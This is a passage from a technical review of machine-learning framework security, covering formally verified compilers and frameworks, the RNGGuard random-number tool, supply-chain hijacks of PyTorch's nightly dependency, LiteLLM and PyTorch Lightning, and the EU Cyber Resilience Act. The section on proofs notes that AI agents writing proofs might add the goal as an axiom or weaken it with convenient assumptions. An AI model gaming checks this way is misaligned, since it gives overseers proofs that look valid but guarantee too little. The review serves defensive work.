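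Checking a rule on small examples doesn't prove it correct. Suppose that, along each dimension of a tensor, one program takes the first half of the elements and another takes every second element, starting with the first. Both then set every element of the result to zero unless at least one of its indices is zero. Given a list of four numbers, both programs keep only the first, so their results match. Given a four-by-four table, both also keep another number from the first row, but the first program keeps the second number in that row and the other program keeps the third. A rule that replaced one program with the other would therefore be correct for one-dimensional tensors but not for two-dimensional ones.

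TensorRight calculates how many dimensions it must check to prove a rule for any number of dimensions, then gives each case to an automatic solver. It proved 115 of the 175 rules, most within a second. It can't express operators that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as `reshape`. The proofs cover the rules as written in TensorRight's own language, so XLA's C++ code could still contain a mistake.

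TensorRight can also help developers write better rules. A comment in XLA's code about one difficult case reads "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general rule that covers this case.

*Teal* (2026) verifies a later stage of compilation, where the compiler rearranges loops, divides work among threads and reuses buffers. It proves that these changes preserve the values that the original instructions compute, but not that those instructions implement the intended formula, so a mistake in them remains after compilation.

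### Training on many machines

Splitting a model across GPUs adds steps that developers can get wrong. For example, if two GPUs share the calculation 1 × 3 + 2 × 4, one gets 3, the other gets 8, and they have to add these to get 11. If a bug removes the addition, training may continue for weeks with wrong values. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs of this general kind in the records of three training systems.

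TrainVerify checks whether a plan for running a model on many machines gives the same results as the model its developers defined for one machine. It divides both into stages and proves that corresponding stages give equal results. To keep the work manageable, it checks smaller tensors and relies on a proof that the result extends to the full size. It verified training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking up to half a day for the largest models.

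The proof covers the plan but not the compilers, GPU kernels or communication software that carry it out. It also assumes exact arithmetic, since adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *AutoParallel* (2026), which describes a tool for splitting PyTorch models automatically, relies on a test for what the proof doesn't cover. Over the last 100 of 1,000 training steps, the loss (a measure of the model's error) with the tool differed from the loss with an existing trainer by 0.80% on average. Changing the existing trainer's layout changed its loss by 0.82%.

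A verified plan doesn't make the communication secure either, because PyTorch's distributed functions still accept unauthenticated connections.

### Frameworks written in Lean

Another approach is to build the framework inside a proof checker. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) describes Certigrad, an early system built this way, with a machine-checked proof that it meets its mathematical specification. Certigrad took only 7% longer than TensorFlow per pass through the data when training a test model, with both running on two CPU cores.

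*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) offers a much wider range of functions in a style similar to PyTorch's. It makes a tensor's shape part of its type, so Lean checks shapes before a program runs and rejects incompatible combinations. It also proves that backpropagation, the method that calculates how each parameter affects the model's error, gives the correct derivative for the whole network if the derivative rule for every operator is correct. The proof assumes exact arithmetic.

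TorchLean can run on a GPU, but its proofs don't cover the GPU code. TorchLean's developers say they assume, and sometimes test, that this code agrees with the verified definitions. Computing without that assumption can be very slow. One step in designing a controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic.

### What a valid proof can leave open

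AI models wrote many of the recent proofs, but users don't have to trust the models' reasoning, because a separate program checks each proof. Browne and colleagues also reject any proof that relies on extra axioms, so an agent can't add the statement it was supposed to prove as an axiom.

The greater risk is that the agent proves too little. It may make the proof easy by adding a starting condition, such as that every tensor is small. Browne and colleagues tell their agent to assume as little as it reasonably can, but they can't ensure that it does.

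The same problem exists with proofs written by people. Someone could prove that the faulty TensorFlow operator from 2021 is memory-safe as long as `preferred_shard` is smaller than the length of the list. The proof would be valid, but the operator would still be vulnerable, because TensorFlow didn't check that callers met this condition. Chatterjee and colleagues repeatedly found this mismatch in GPU code, where the code around a kernel accepted inputs that the kernel couldn't handle safely.

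A specification may also permit the attack. A TensorFlow operator that reads files could be free of memory errors and always return the file its caller named, yet a malicious model could still use it to steal a password file. Likewise, a correct implementation of pickle would still run an attacker's commands.

Proving least privilege would need a different kind of specification, for example that loading a model never opens a file outside the model's folder. None of the systems described here proves such a property for a framework. Small file parsers, such as llama.cpp's GGUF parser, would be a sensible place to start proving memory safety. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) recommends that developers of verified software state what they verified, against which specification and under what assumptions. This would help users avoid mistaking a proof about arithmetic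 for a proof of security.

### RNGGuard: enforcing a policy on random numbers

RNGGuard enforces a security rule in PyTorch without proving the framework correct. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) introduces it to protect the random numbers that PyTorch uses to shuffle data, set initial parameters and add noise for privacy.

Frameworks produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce them. TensorFlow Federated, which trains models on data held by many participants, took the seed for some of its privacy noise from the server's clock. A participant who could narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window would have only ten million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond. They could then remove the noise and learn more about other people's data. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the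 operating system, which is safer, but its standard generators still aren't secure enough for privacy noise.

RNGGuard works in two phases. First, its developers identify PyTorch's basic random functions, partly by hand, and a code-analysis tool finds every function that depends on them. The user then imports RNGGuard before PyTorch and chooses one of two modes:

- Static mode applies rules based on this analysis. It replaces the basic functions with versions that have a safe seed, and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise.
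- Dynamic mode tests samples of the numbers as the program runs and warns if they don't follow the expected distribution.

Prabhu and colleagues measured how much RNGGuard slows training by training a small image classifier for one pass through its data. Without privacy noise, this took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. With privacy noise, static mode added 16.5% to the training time and dynamic mode added 650%. They also tried a version of dynamic mode that tests the random numbers in a separate thread. Training with privacy noise took 55 seconds without RNGGuard, 571 when training waited for every test, and 374 when the tests ran in parallel. Testing only every tenth sequence reduced this to 108 seconds.

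Static mode gives the more useful guarantee for privacy. If the list of basic functions is complete, every function that relies on them gets a safe seed and, where necessary, a secure generator. Dynamic mode can't detect a predictable seed, because numbers that an attacker can reproduce may still have the right distribution. It did detect a tampered function that set a model's initial parameters using the wrong distribution. But it warns whenever the p-value is below 0.01, so even a perfect generator would trigger a warning in about 1% of tests.

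RNGGuard also runs in the same process as the code it protects. It replaces Python functions in memory, and a malicious package in that process could presumably replace them again.

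## How are frameworks kept secure after release?

Developers release new versions to fix reported flaws, but a fix protects only the users who install it, and many install it late. Installing every new version immediately is also dangerous. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of at least three popular packages for AI software, and the victims were people who had just downloaded the latest release. Package signatures did not prevent the best-documented of these attacks, because the project's own release system signed the malicious version.

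### From a private report to an installed fix

CVE-2025-1550, the Keras flaw that let a model file name any Python function as a layer, followed a typical route:

1. Digregorio and colleagues reported it privately to Google's Open Source Security Team.
2. Keras's developers wrote a fix.
3. They released the fix in Keras 3.9.0 on March 5, 2025.
4. Google gave the flaw a CVE number, which lets scanners and security staff look for vulnerable versions.
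5. Users installed the new version, either directly or because another package required it.

Nobody appears to have timed all these steps across several frameworks, but some dates are available for flaws described earlier.

| Flaw | Delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, first GGUF errors (2024) | Report to patch | Within a week |
| Keras, pickle hidden in a parameter file | Report to fix | About 11 months, with no advisory |
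| llama.cpp, the ten DEF CON flaws | First report to CVE numbers | About ten months |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | Fixed version to public disclosure | Three months |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Advisory to listing as an exploited flaw | Almost nine months |

The delay gave Transformers users three months to upgrade before the flaw became widely known, but they had no warning that the upgrade was urgent. Meanwhile, an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

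Some flaws have no fix to install. Digregorio and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and others of the supply chain for large language models, in which only 56% of the vulnerabilities had fixes. That supply chain includes much more than frameworks.

### Who does the work, and who pays?

Paid developers and volunteers both help keep Keras and llama.cpp secure. Google employs developers who work on Keras, and llama.cpp's core maintainers are also paid. Maintainers have to assess every vulnerability report, including the growing number that people produce with AI tools. Security companies such as JFrog and Cyera find many of the flaws at their own expense, and presumably benefit from the publicity.

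Most Python users install frameworks from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which the nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports two security positions at the foundation. People create 700 to 800 projects on PyPI every day, so the staff rely on outside researchers and users to report malware. PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 such reports that year, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day.

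### Old versions of Keras

The release of Keras 3.9.0 gives some idea of how quickly users upgrade. Digregorio and colleagues counted PyPI downloads from March 5, 2025, when 3.9.0 came out, to March 26, the day before the next release. Version 3.9.0 had the most downloads. Next came 2.15.0, with 1.1 million, and 2.13.1, with 900,000, both of which date from 2023. Apart from 3.9.0, no version of Keras 3 had more than 500,000.

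One reason may be that older versions of TensorFlow require a matching version of Keras, so anyone who installs an old TensorFlow also gets an old Keras. To upgrade Keras, they must also upgrade TensorFlow and perhaps rewrite parts of their program.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. An automatic testing system may download the same package many times a day, while a company may download it once and copy it to hundreds of machines. Someone who installed Keras in 2023 and never upgraded doesn't appear in the data. These flaws matter when someone loads a model from a stranger, and downloads don't show who does that. The data show that new installations of old versions were common in the three weeks after the fix, but not what share of users remained vulnerable. Digregorio and colleagues present the figures only as a hint.

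### The false PyTorch dependency of December 2022

A user who upgrades promptly has to trust everyone who can affect the new version. PyTorch's developers publish nightly builds, which are unfinished versions for testing. In 2022, the Linux builds required a package called `torchtriton`, which the developers hosted on their own site. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's site, so it fetched the malicious package.

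PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had used pip to install a Linux nightly build between December 25 and 30. Stable versions were not affected. The malicious program ran only if the user's code imported the `triton` package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. It collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, along with the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. The developers renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

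Model names can cause similar confusion. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, cite a 2023 report that attackers could register Hugging Face names that had belonged to legitimate models. A program that still used the old name would then load the attacker's model.

### Hijacked packages in 2026

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble those of popular packages. The attackers described below took over genuine packages, so users who typed the right name still got malware.

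LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Attackers first compromised it in March 2026, after breaking into the project behind Trivy, a security scanner. According to Akamai, they had stolen an access token by exploiting a misconfigured build workflow at Trivy. This led to the exposure of a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. Attackers can use tokens stolen from a developer to take over that developer's packages, so one attack can lead to others.

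In April, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a framework built on PyTorch that simplifies training. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) describes how hidden code ran as soon as a program imported the library. The code started a background process and downloaded software to run a large, disguised program. In their advisory, *PYSEC-2026-508* (OSV, 2026), the maintainers list two malicious versions and tell users to replace any passwords and keys the attackers might have obtained. When the maintainers last updated the advisory, on May 12, they were still investigating how the attackers got in.

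Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that in November attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, in about half an hour.

A hijacked dependency can do harm without opening files or network connections, so a monitor that watches only system calls would miss such an attack. Gao and colleagues show that any Python package can change the variables and functions of the program that imports it. In their simplest example, a dependency changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3. A dependency could also hide a model's parameters in the images the model generates, with up to 24 KB in a 256-by-256-pixel image.

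### How LiteLLM signed a malicious release

The second attack on LiteLLM succeeded in October 2026, after the project had tightened its release process. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's own account:

1. On May 27, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key.
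2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found the token that let the agents propose code changes. It belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organization, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
3. The attacker added build workflows that collected stored secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. Using the owner's token, the attacker turned off restrictions on the release system and made it fetch the package from a malicious repository.
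5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Approval for a release normally had to come from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the rule.

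The agents only needed to propose changes, and a token limited to that job wouldn't have let anyone turn off the restrictions on the release system. Least privilege therefore matters as much in the systems that build a package as in the package itself.

PyPI froze the malicious version of LiteLLM after an hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

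### What each defense proves

| Defense | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with a checksum | The file is the one the user chose earlier | Whether that version was safe |
| Reproducible build | The package matches the published source code | Whether the source code is safe |
| Publishing with short-lived credentials | The upload came from the project's registered release system | Whether an attacker controls that system |
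| Signed package | Which release system published it | Whether its code is harmless |
| Signed model | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | Whether the model is harmless |
| List of components | Which packages the software contains | Whether those packages are safe |

Users can pin packages as well as model repositories. PyPI recommends a lock file, which contains each package's exact version and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents). `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so it doesn't detect a changed file. Pinning would have protected existing LiteLLM users in both attacks. PyPI estimated from March downloads that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's incident report, lists unpinned installations from PyPI as affected in October.

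Pinned software, however, doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. PyPI also suggests a waiting period, such as refusing any release less than three days old. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, but it might not have protected everyone from the false PyTorch dependency, which pip installed for about five days. Some update tools, including Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes. That is a good compromise if the tool identifies those fixes from a published advisory and not from the package's own description of the update.

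With a reproducible build, anyone can build the package from its source code and get exactly the same file. Comparing the published package with such a build could have exposed the October release, because LiteLLM's official source code would have produced a different file. The comparison wouldn't help if an attacker had changed the official source code.

Trusted Publishing is PyPI's system for short-lived credentials. A project registers its release workflow with PyPI, which then gives that workflow a temporary token for each upload. If the project has no permanent publishing token, attackers can't steal one as they did in March. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after that attack, but in October the attacker took over the release workflow itself.

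Trusted Publishing also makes it easy to sign packages. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes an attestation as a signed statement that records which repository and workflow published a package. According to Sigstore, projects that use Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations automatically, so maintainers have no signing keys to manage. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones says attestations helped investigators trace an attack on Ultralytics, which makes YOLO models, although they did not prevent it.

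More than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing by the end of 2025, and 17% of that year's uploads had attestations. The share of uploads through Trusted Publishing passed 25% in October, according to PyPI (2025). These figures cover all Python software, so they don't show whether PyTorch, TensorFlow or Hugging Face's libraries use Trusted Publishing. Hugging Face scans repositories on its hub for leaked passwords and keys, which addresses the kind of mistake that began the October attack.

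Signing a model is much like signing a package. Digregorio and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Meiklejohn and others that proposes cryptographic protection for models. A signature could confirm that the photo-labeling service's classifier came from a known organization, but the service's owner would still have to decide whether to trust that organization.

Component lists are mainly useful after an incident. A company with complete lists can quickly find which of its programs contain LiteLLM 1.107.0. The lists are especially important for machine learning packages because these have so many dependencies. Gao and colleagues counted 305 for Transformers, including indirect ones and those needed only for development, compared with 14 for `requests`, a widely used Python package for web connections.

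### Do machine learning developers pay less attention?

Gao and colleagues also examined how often developers discuss protections against supply-chain attacks. They collected 549,635 GitHub issues and proposed code changes, up to October 31, 2024, from 50 popular deep learning projects. One language model picked out items that might be relevant, and a more capable one identified the protections in each. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand. The method found 97.8% of the relevant items, but about a fifth of those it selected were irrelevant.

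The researchers repeated the analysis on 302,033 items from 50 popular Linux-related projects. The table includes two of these projects: Podman, which runs containers, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript.

| Project | Issues and proposed changes | Relevant to supply-chain security | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 18,293 | 160 | 0.87% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1,668 | 1.40% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1,108 | 1.83% |
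| Transformers | 28,867 | 883 | 3.06% |
| PyTorch Lightning | 17,225 | 743 | 4.31% |
| Node.js | 52,910 | 1,469 | 2.78% |
| Podman | 22,554 | 1,086 | 4.82% |

The two groups had similar distributions overall, so machine learning developers don't seem unusually careless. Among the machine learning projects, the basic frameworks had lower shares than many projects built on them. Gao and colleagues argue that machine learning projects need to meet a higher standard than other software because they have more dependencies and their models can be attacked in additional ways.

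The share of a project's discussions that are about security is a weak measure of how secure the project is. A project can have a low share because its users ask many questions about other subjects, or because its developers discuss security privately. PyTorch Lightning had one of the highest shares, but attackers still compromised it in 2026.

Developers discussed version pinning at least ten times in 21 of the 50 machine learning projects, usually because they wanted consistent results. They discussed isolating code that often in only six projects. No project had ten discussions about registering similar package names before an attacker could, although PyTorch had used a dummy package for this purpose after the 2022 attack.

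In most of the projects, maintainers merged about 75% to 90% of the security-related changes they had finished considering. PyTorch's rate was much lower, perhaps partly because its developers usually merge changes through a bot, and GitHub then displays them as closed instead of merged. But maintainers did reject some changes, including two proposals to remove optional dependencies as a precaution against supply-chain attacks. One maintainer explained that the package, `fsspec`, was small and that many users needed the feature that relied on it.

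### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026.

These rules apply to manufacturers, such as a company that sells a photo program with PyTorch inside. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer can't postpone these reports, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, but the authority that receives one may delay sharing it on narrow security grounds.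 Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, which would probably include a hijacked release. They file their reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The reporting rules also cover products that were already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but must handle vulnerabilities only during the support period. A manufacturer might therefore have to report attacks on an old version of a framework in its product without having to fix that version. It doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

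Open-source stewards have lighter duties. A steward is an organization that supports open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer, and the PyTorch Foundation may well be one. The official text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, requires stewards to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting.

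Stewards will also have some mandatory reporting duties, but these don't seem to have started. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that manufacturers must report from September 11, 2026, and that the platform will serve stewards "once applicable". NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report. ENISA's narrower wording fits the timetable better, since most of the Act's other provisions apply only from December 2027.
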